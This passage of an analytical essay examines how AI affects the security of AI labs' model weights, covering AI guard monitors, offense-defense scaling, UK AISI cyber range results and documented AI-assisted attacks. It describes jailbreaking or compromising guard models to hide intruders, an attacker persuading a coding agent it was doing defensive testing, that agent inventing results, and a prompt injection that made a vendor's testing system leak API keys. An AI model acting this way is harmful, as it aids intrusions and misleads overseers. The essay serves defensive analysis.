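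This kind of spending should favour the lab for code that only the lab can see, because attackers can't study code they don't have. For shared components, a state could match or exceed the lab's budget. It would also need to find only one flaw that the lab had missed or not yet fixed, so the lab would have to spend considerably more than the state to be in an equally good position.

Labs are in a much better position than most companies to defend themselves with AI. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a leading lab, unlike a three-person startup, can hire people to respond to incidents, build its own monitoring and use its most advanced internal model without limits. So if AI helps any organisation defend itself, it should help the labs early. But in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, the former US defence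 official Carol Kuntz says that besides access to a model, defenders need secure infrastructure, effective workflows, human oversight and the ability to turn a discovered flaw into a fix that people can install.

### Missing logs and reluctant staff

A reader with experience of corporate security raised similar practical problems in the comments on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. An AI monitor can read only what the company records, and recording more is a large, continuing investment. Many organisations don't record which internet addresses their machines look up, because the volume is so high. Software that monitors individual computers leaves out many events to avoid slowing the machine or filling the database. Operating systems also offer many ways to do the same thing, so an employee who knows the company monitors one can use another.

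In the earlier example, this means some of the million actions never reach the monitor. If the company records only half of the actions a thief might take, even a perfect AI would catch at most half of them. AI could probably help with this too, by writing the software that collects logs and pointing out what is missing. The company would still have to pay for storage, but one that spends billions on computing can afford a great deal of it.

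It is less certain that labs want to secure themselves this way. Joshua Saxe, who was Meta's technical lead for AI security until recently, told ChinaTalk that the teams that train and test models work under enormous time pressure, with a security culture like that of a graduate student computer lab. He said that nobody seems to have been monitoring the models that broke into Hugging Face, although it was standard practice to have people do so. Saxe has not worked at OpenAI and said that he couldn't speak directly to what happened there. If he is right, the lab had the technology and staff for basic monitoring, and cheaper AI labour would not have been enough to make someone set it up. Saxe is not pessimistic about the technology, though. The interview also covers why AI has so far favoured defenders, and one of the reasons given is "superhuman network monitoring".

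The same commenter on Shlegeris's post thinks permissions are difficult because the largest gains come from working out how people could do their jobs with less access, and people dislike changing how they work, especially if the new way has more steps. At a lab that is moving as fast as it can, staff who see a restriction as pointless may threaten to join a competitor. Even if an AI writes the permissions overnight, the lab still has to persuade senior researchers to accept them.

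The commenter also suggests that employees would give up their direct access without much persuasion if asking an AI to do a task were faster or more reliable than doing it by hand. This seems plausible for routine administration, which few people enjoy. It is less plausible for exploratory research, where people often don't know what they need until they have looked around. Trying to make an AI assistant that useful may also weaken security, since the quickest way to do it is to give the assistant access to everything.

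### Guards that are worth attacking

Another objection is that the AI guards would become a weakness. A comment on Shlegeris's post compares them to an immune system, which can attack the body it is supposed to protect. The more access and authority a lab gives its guards, the more an attacker gains by taking control of one. A compromised guard could hide the intruder's activity, delete or forge evidence, and accuse the employee who noticed something wrong. Investigators would then have to choose between the employee's word and the records of a system they had learned to trust. The commenter notes that intelligence agencies already target system administrators because an administrator's account gives access to everything else.

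This objection rests largely on jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that make a model ignore its instructions. Shlegeris calls jailbreaks a crucial problem and doesn't assume that labs will solve it. He suggests three ways to cope with it. The lab could run a separate check for signs that someone has manipulated the guard. It could also keep the attacker's words away from the guard, since an AI that investigates unusual network traffic may need only the times, sizes and destinations of the transfers. And it could rely on insiders being unable to practise safely, since the lab can dismiss someone after the first attempt, even if the hundredth would have worked.

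That last point holds for employees. If each attempt has a 28 percent chance of going unnoticed, an employee who needs three attempts has only about a 2 percent chance of never being caught (0.28³). But the point doesn't apply as easily to outsiders who use an employee's login. When the lab catches them, they lose only the login, rather than their job or their freedom, and they can come back with another. With ten stolen logins and one attempt on each, the chance that at least one attempt goes unnoticed is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96 percent, if the lab learns nothing from those it catches, though a competent lab would learn a good deal from the first or second. Shlegeris also concedes that spies could study publicly available models at home, so they would not arrive entirely unprepared.

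The newsletter issue *AI #68*, published a few days after the post, criticised this reliance on limited attempts and layered defences, saying it would horrify anyone with a true security mindset. It also objected that the plan fails if the threat comes from the AI itself. Shlegeris had deliberately set that possibility aside by assuming that the guard models were not trying to subvert the lab's security, and he added that a lab could use such trusted models to watch others that it trusted less. The plan requires a model capable enough to recognise a clever attack and still safe enough to have wide access. Another commenter on the post doubted that a lab would have such a model at the right time, since it might go straight from models too weak for the job to models too capable to trust.

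The danger depends heavily on what the guard can do. If an AI can only read a copy of the logs and raise alarms, an attacker who takes control of it can silence those alarms or flood the security team with false ones, but can't use it to destroy the original records or reach the weights. The lab would be no worse off than without the guard, unless it had cut other checks after adding it. Fine-grained permissions are also fairly safe, because people can inspect the rules the AI writes before they take effect, and ordinary software then enforces them. Trust displacement is the most exposed of the four policies because it moves dangerous access from many employees to one kind of AI. An attacker who learns to deceive that AI gains the access of everyone it replaced.

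A lab could therefore adopt most of Shlegeris's plan without creating the all-powerful guards that the objection describes. But an AI that may only raise alarms has to wait for a person to respond, and an automated attacker may have finished by then. OpenAI compromises by allowing automatic responses within set bounds. Brockman recommends that other companies start with AI that can read logs but change nothing, while a person makes every decision, and let it close alerts by itself only for narrowly defined false alarms. This gradual approach also addresses a worry in the comments on the post that the models of 2024 would have broken things constantly even without an attack.

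### What mathematical proof can and cannot settle

The immune-system comment also distinguishes using AI to build a better model from using it to build a safer lab. A lab can test whether a new model designed by AI agents is smarter than the previous one. But if the agents design a new security system, the lab can test it against every attack it thinks of and still miss a hole. Better rehearsal reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

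Formal verification can prevent some flaws that testing might miss. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Suppose the specification for a small program limits outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day. A tester could try a million sequences of requests and miss the one that resets the counter. A valid proof would rule out all such sequences.

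Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step and rejects any proof with an error. Formal verification is therefore one of the few security tasks that a lab could give to a model it suspects of being compromised, as long as people understand the specification and trust the checker. This partly answers the worry about guards, since a lab could replace an AI that watches the exit with a small program that provably enforces the limit.

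Brockman says that OpenAI's models are good enough at mathematical proof to verify software in ways that people have found intractable, but he names no OpenAI system that they have verified. Abbey Chaver, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also calls formal verification a promising way to reach very high security standards. From a survey of the field that Chaver describes as fairly shallow, Chaver estimates that 120 to 150 people work on securing AI-written code by any method. Chaver also counts about 120 people who have significantly advanced the protection of AI infrastructure against the most extreme risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. With so few specialists, AI labour could make an enormous difference, but the same few people would have to judge whether its specifications were right.

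A verified system fails mainly when its specification is wrong. If the people who wrote the ten-gigabyte rule forgot about a backup service with its own connection, the program would follow the rule while the weights left through the backup. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and any unverified software, and they can't show that a request comes from the right person. If a program is proven to release a file only after two employees approve, an intruder with two stolen logins can still get the file. Of the 38 attack routes that RAND compiled, twelve involve physical access or human intelligence, and verified software does little to stop most of those twelve.

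Many proofs also leave out side channels, which are indirect traces, such as the time a calculation takes, that let one program learn about another on the same machine. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* compares this problem to sharing a bathroom. You learn when your housemate showers unless the house restricts who may use the bathroom when, which wastes time. Preventing similar leaks between users of a shared computer wastes capacity. More broadly, the post warns that labs in a period of very fast AI progress may abandon existing technology that protects them because it makes their new ways of working less efficient. Cheap AI labour makes laborious security policies practical, but if thousands of AI researchers depend on the same computers, every percentage point of capacity that a lab gives up to keep them separate slows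 its research.

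## The view that attackers gain first and defenders later

Anthropic and the security writer Bruce Schneier expect AI to make attacks easier for a few years, while the world's software is full of old, unfixed flaws, and then to make software so much sounder that defenders end up better off than before. For an AI lab, the order may matter more than the eventual outcome, because a theft of weights can't be undone.

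### What Anthropic and Schneier expect

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day Anthropic announced the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare it to fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard way of protecting open-source software. The Anthropic team believes language models will "eventually" follow the same course, because developers will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could gain more than defenders if labs release models carelessly, and the team expects a "fraught" transition even if labs are careful.

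The comparison with fuzzers may be too reassuring. A fuzzer finds a crash, but an attacker needs an expert to turn it into a working attack. Mythos Preview can often do both jobs. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model. Attackers therefore stand to gain more from language models than they did from fuzzers.

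Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its most powerful model, as Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay for The Guardian. He suggests that the company couldn't afford a general release anyway, and that hinting at a model's abilities without proving them is a good way to raise a valuation. Yet he also expects attackers to gain first and defenders later. He thinks the short term looks more dangerous because many systems can't be patched, many others could be but aren't, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the long run, he thinks AI will write much more secure software, which gives defenders the advantage.

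The forecast is somewhat more credible because a critic of the announcement agrees with it, though neither he nor Anthropic offers a measurement that would show when the bad period ends. An earlier post on his site, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also rejects the idea of a permanent imbalance between attack and defence. It predicts that results will vary with the kind of flaw, since AI can find, verify and patch some flaws automatically.

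### Why equal growth can help attackers first

The theory behind this view predates today's language models. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments together. The two increases may not cancel out, which the paper illustrates with a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little, because the attacker goes through the gap. A wall along all of it costs twice as much but is far more than twice as effective. France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of forts against Germany, along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done noticeably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

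In software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both sides search more, the attacker at first has more flaws to use, but eventually the defender has found so many that few are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

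In their formula, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws, the number it found multiplied by the share that the defender missed. If both sides find the same share p, the result is N·p·(1−p). The table shows a system with 100 flaws.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender also finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
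|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |

This is a simplified illustration, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The two sides search independently, so a flaw that one side finds is no likelier than any other to turn up in the other side's search.
- Both sides search equally well.
- The defender fixes everything it finds, immediately and on every machine.
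- Nobody adds new flaws in the meantime.
- All flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful.

Garfinkel and Dafoe changed some of their assumptions, such as by letting the two sides' discoveries overlap more or giving extra effort diminishing returns, and still found that attackers gain first and defenders later.

The defender in the table has to do a lot of work before it is better off. When it has fixed 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has as many to use as at the start. The defender's task is harder if the attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the defender has found 50 of the 100, the attacker needs about 2 units to expect one usable flaw. The attacker needs 10 units if the defender has found 90, and 100 if it has found 99. Most of the benefit comes at the end of the search, so a lab that stops at 90 percent has done most of the work but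 gained only a small part of the protection. Stealing weights usually takes more than one flaw, however, so a lab's position is better than in this example.

### Does AI search follow the model?

The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* applies the same reasoning to Mythos Preview. It describes the human search for flaws as sparse, because there is so much software and so few people can examine it. Fuzzing didn't change this much, since someone has to set it up separately for each program. AI models need little preparation, so they can make the search dense for the first time.

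The author guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If attackers searched the same code equally well, the formula would give them 16 to 21 usable flaws out of 100. That is down from the peak of 25 but about twice the 9 at the start of the table. So even if the guess is right, defenders of that code would be in the bad period once attackers had a comparable model, unless the two sides found many of the same flaws.

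Attackers and defenders might well find the same flaws, especially if both used the same model. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than human experts do, which would help defenders, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. For example, if each side found 50 of 100 flaws and 40 were the same, the attacker would have only 10 usable flaws, compared with 25 if 25 were the same. Attackers can reduce the overlap by looking where defenders haven't. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports that they already do this with fuzzing by concentrating on code that the fuzzers have not reached.

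The scaling argument alone therefore doesn't prove that a bad period is coming. A stronger reason to expect one is that AI also helps attackers exploit known flaws. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of flaws under attack, while about 4,000 new flaws carried a critical rating. The LessWrong author thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest. A published fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built exploits from only a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anyone who installs the fix late is then in more danger than before it came out.

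The later shift towards defenders also may not extend to every kind of attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win because the flaws run out and a fixed flaw is useless to the attacker. Missile defence is different because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship probably can't fire enough of them to stop every missile, so more attacking missiles hit when both sides fire more. Deceptive messages to a lab's staff may resemble missiles more than software flaws. If each message has a 1 percent chance of fooling someone, 100 messages succeed once on average and 10,000 succeed 100 times, even if every message gets the same scrutiny as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks to future work. The LessWrong author similarly expects AI-written exploits to become less of a threat as flaws become scarce, but thinks AI agents breaking into live networks may remain a big problem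 for a long time.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University takes no position on whether attackers or defenders will gain first. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about its character. He then considered how each would change as AI improved and as more people got access to it. He found 44 likely effects and concluded that the field is too varied for one answer. He calls his individual judgements preliminary.

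His list still helps show which of the attackers' advantages are temporary. Defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running while they repair them. Both mainly cause delay, which AI may shorten. But attackers will always be able to choose their target and moment, and will still need only one success. These lasting advantages matter most against targets as attractive as the labs, so the labs may gain less from AI than the average defender.

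### Why the order matters more to a lab

An ordinary firm with a 5 percent chance of a serious breach each year can expect one breach over 20 years. If AI raises the risk to 20 percent for two years and then lowers it to 1 percent for the other 18, the firm can expect 0.58 breaches, so it is much better off despite the two years of higher risk.

A lab with the same yearly risks might have a model whose weights are worth stealing only for the first two years, until better models replace it. The chance that someone steals the weights in that time is about 10 percent without AI and 36 percent with it. The 18 safe years that follow don't help protect that model, because its weights are no longer worth stealing. These risks are invented, but they show how the same sequence can be good for the economy and bad for a lab.

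The lab's later models would be better protected in the safer years, unless earlier intruders were still inside. Fixing a flaw doesn't remove someone who has already used it to steal passwords or install a hidden way back in. The lab would have to search for such intruders before it could rely on its better software.

The danger to the lab depends on whether the bad period coincides with the years when its models are most valuable. The LessWrong author expects the rough transition to fall in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the pessimists think theft would do the most damage at about that stage. If both forecasts are right, the worst period for software security would end just before the weights became most valuable. But neither forecast is precise enough to rely on, and a one-year delay in fixing the world's software would make the two periods overlap.

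### Giving defenders the first turn

If the danger is in the transition, the obvious policy is to let defenders use each new capability before attackers have it. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix important software. Anthropic warned at the time that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

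The earlier illustration shows why a head start for defenders could help. If attackers find a share a of N flaws and defenders find a share d, attackers can use N·a·(1−d) of them. Both sides begin at 10 percent, which leaves 9 usable flaws out of 100. If defenders get the new model first and reach 50 percent while attackers stay at 10, the number falls to 5. If attackers then reach 50 percent just as defenders reach 90, it is still 5. When both sides improve together, the number peaks at 25. If attackers got the model first, they would have 45 usable flaws. In theory, then, a head start for defenders can remove the worst of the bad period, as long as they use the time to install fixes and not just to find flaws.

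*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, another essay on Schneier's site, objects that Anthropic, a private company, is choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure get this protection first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. The essay accepts that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly, but calls for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for outside researchers.

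The same essay also questions whether 50 organisations can cover enough software. Language models work best on code like the code in their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker with expertise in one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness, while its defenders might have no access to the model. A lab's own systems for managing training runs are also unusual software, but the lab has both the model and the people who wrote the code, so it is in a much better position than a hospital.

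The head start may also be smaller than it looks. Schneier points out that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He also notes that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, comparable to Mythos Preview.

### If new flaws keep arriving

As Garfinkel and Dafoe note, defenders gain the advantage later only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. If new code adds 100 flaws a year and each side independently finds 90 percent of them, attackers find nine each year that defenders miss. Attackers would keep getting new flaws to use even if defenders searched this well indefinitely.

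There are reasons to think new flaws will keep appearing. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that companies add features, their vendors change the underlying code, and even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. They also cite Lohn, who expects AI to lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect. Schneier considers "instant software", which an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation. He expects a lot of it to stay on networks for years, though much of it may not last long. Attackers will seldom see this code, but they will be able to study whatever people upload to shared libraries.

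AI can also check code before release, when attackers can't yet use its flaws. If developers reduced the 100 new flaws a year to 10, the nine usable ones would fall to about one. Anthropic and the LessWrong author base their long-term optimism on this kind of checking. Whether the bad period ends depends much more on how many flaws new code has than on how many old ones AI finds. Checking is harder for a lab, because its researchers constantly rewrite their code and may not want to wait.

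New models could also restart the cycle. If next year's model can find a hundred flaws that no current tool can find, both sides will begin a new search and attackers may gain first again. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that this probably won't happen on the same scale, because severe flaws are usually simple to spot once somebody reads the right code, and Mythos Preview was often the first to read it. The main exceptions are some memory errors, flaws that depend on precise timing and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

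One of Anthropic's examples fits this argument badly. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could reach it only by combining two bugs with an arithmetic overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. People had certainly looked at that code before. A single example can't show how common such flaws are, but it suggests a stronger model could find more of them in code others have already searched.

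### Suppliers that never reach the good period

The scaling argument also assumes that defenders increase their efforts when attackers do. Murphy and Stone think this is realistic for a small group of "leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had it fixed before release. They argue that it is unrealistic for most companies, the "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

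Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble. Few people had the skill to attack, arrests deterred some of those who did, and much of the work needed a human. A firm with weak defences could go unharmed because nobody had the time to attack it. AI reduces the work each attack takes, so more of these firms become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to spend more on security only after they have suffered substantial damage.

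Until such a firm changes its habits, better AI makes its position worse, and it does not reach the second phase, in which defenders gain. If it keeps finding 10 percent of its flaws while attackers go from finding 10 percent to 50 and then 90, the number of flaws attackers can use rises from 9 in every 100 to 45 and then 81.

Labs are probably at the leading edge, but some of the companies they depend on aren't. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, for example, came through outside contractors. Even if a lab removed nearly all the flaws from its own software over several years, a small supplier with a login to the lab's systems could remain as easy to break into as before.

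States could already get into most such suppliers, so the change matters most for criminal groups that lacked the skill or the time. Labs can reduce the risk without waiting for every supplier to modernise. They can require prompt updates in their contracts, lend suppliers their own models to find flaws, and limit what each supplier's login can reach. Limiting access helps even if the supplier ignores the other two measures, because an intruder who takes over an account with no route to the weights still has to do most of the work of stealing them.

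## How well AI attacks defended networks

The three forecasts differ partly because nobody knows whether a model that can break into a test network could break into one as well defended as a lab's. The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, or simulated networks. In spring 2026, the best models could take over small, undefended networks. By December, two models could take over a hardened network, though still with nobody monitoring it.

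### Ranges that nobody defended

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete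 it in AISI's tests.

| Results published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No result given |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck may explain part of the rise from three to six, but other tests also show improvement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites results that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. On a simulated company network, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. By July, an open-weight model had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

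AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple them in a year. By February 2026, it estimated that they were doubling every 4.7 months, which would increase them nearly sixfold in a year.

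Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI can't estimate that version's time horizon precisely because its longest task takes only 12 hours. It also doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. For more than half of the tasks, AISI used experts' estimates of how long the task takes instead of timing people.

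Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the newest models were in line with long-term trends. He cited, among other evidence, a software engineering test on which researchers had forecast a score of 87 percent for early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of the year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent. This test is weaker evidence on this point than AISI's results, because its scores can't exceed 100 percent, which hides large jumps, and because AISI measured hacking directly.

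These results don't show that a model could steal from a lab. The two ranges have no defensive tools or security staff, and a model can try hundreds of approaches without being penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain that leads to the goal. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

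### A hardened network

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, a range that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. This makes it more like an AI lab than the earlier ranges. The network has separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and each computer runs software that looks for malicious activity. The range's builders, who included the US security company SpecterOps, did not plant a route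 through it for attackers, and the NCSC helped review its security.

The model had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for an administrator account that controls the Windows machines in the research section. It received no guidance beyond the objective. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

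GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. This behaviour suggests that the models can do more than recognise well-known flaws, which matters for a lab that has already fixed the obvious ones.

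One of AISI's many caveats is that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login. This makes the result less informative about an attack from the internet. The mistake matters less for a lab worried about suppliers and insiders, because a compromised contractor might give an attacker similar or better initial access.

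The state of the Windows machines may matter more. They lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Since the goal was to steal a login secret, leaving it on might have made the task harder. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks.

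For the test, OpenAI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, which OpenAI says it has strengthened with each launch since February 2026. But a state with its own model of similar ability would face none of them.

The test also ended well before a theft would be complete. An intruder with the administrator's password would still have to find the weights and copy terabytes of data past any egress limit. Zero Energy therefore provides evidence about stealing credentials and moving through a network, but almost none about these last two stages.

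Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. This is a fairly safe claim, because many companies have weaker defences than the one simulated in the test. He also warns that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that warning applies to AI labs.

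Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives optimists some support. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened ones. This needn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A lab could have stronger protections than Zero Energy and still have a few much weaker servers.

### Hiding from the defenders

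The biggest gap in the Zero Energy test is that it had no security team. The range's software could respond automatically to some attacks, but no person or AI agent investigated alerts or cut off the intruder. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Eight months later, Zero Energy still didn't test whether a model could evade a capable team, as Haigh points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

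A watchful security team could make a break-in much less likely to succeed. Suppose a break-in takes 100 actions, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of making the defenders notice and stop it. Even an intruder that could solve every technical problem would finish only about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If it hid better and the risk per action fell to 0.5 percent, it would finish about 61 percent of the time. Once models can solve the technical problems almost every time, attackers would gain much more from stealth than from further hacking skill.

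Some evidence suggests that AI models are improving more slowly at stealth than at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 51 percent on evasion, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and 52 percent. In March 2026 the NCSC also found that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. These findings cover only a few models, so results for the next generation could easily differ.

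Speed can partly make up for poor stealth. If a security team took 24 hours to investigate an alert raised at the start of an attack in Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would usually have finished by then, while GPT-6 Astra would usually still be working. A lab whose AI investigates alerts within minutes would have plenty of time to stop either model.

Attackers have already automated one way of evading detection. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. This works against products that recognise known malicious files. It would help much less against the monitoring of each account's activity that Shlegeris proposes.

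### What attackers have done with AI

Known attacks have been less inventive than the Zero Energy runs. The best-known is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

The group convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent looked for flaws, exploited them, collected credentials, moved through networks and sorted stolen data. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

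Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, but the use of one AI system to link the stages together and work on many targets at once was new. GTG-1002 used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low-risk, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

GTG-1002 was unusual for its time. Guru and colleagues classified activity up to March 2026 by 832 banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse. They found that 69 percent used AI to develop attack tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, the stage at which a lab's internal defences matter most.

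That may be changing. The share of accounts rated at least medium-risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year studied to 56 percent in the second. The rating measures how worrying the use of AI was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The team says better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic's September report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. AI directly carried out or coordinated attacks in most of them, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations. It broke into an education-technology company and a retailer's production systems, and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

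The group did work that used to require a team of specialists, though two of its operators were undergraduates. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they weren't complete novices. The group's AI agents split up the work, kept notes between sessions and continued some of the research while the operators were away. One part of the operation examined the software in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

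A French-speaking activist apparently working alone gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Nothing suggests that these targets were as well defended as a leading lab.

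Attackers in these cases mostly used old methods, such as stealing credentials, sending deceptive messages and exploiting unpatched software. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique, though some used previously unknown flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that fears of AI inventing attacks by itself distract from the more urgent problem of AI speeding up existing methods. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI does not yet give attackers access where basic security is sound.

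Zero Energy makes that last claim harder to defend, at least in a simulation. Known attacks have also used models less capable than the best ones. The operations in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the company found no hacking with the more capable Mythos or Fable. So the record mostly covers what people did with weaker or better-guarded models, and only the cases Anthropic caught.

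### Outsiders who attacked AI developers

At least one outsider has used AI to target a lab's unreleased model. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. The attacker hid malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The system followed them and gave the attacker the vendor's API keys for models from several providers.

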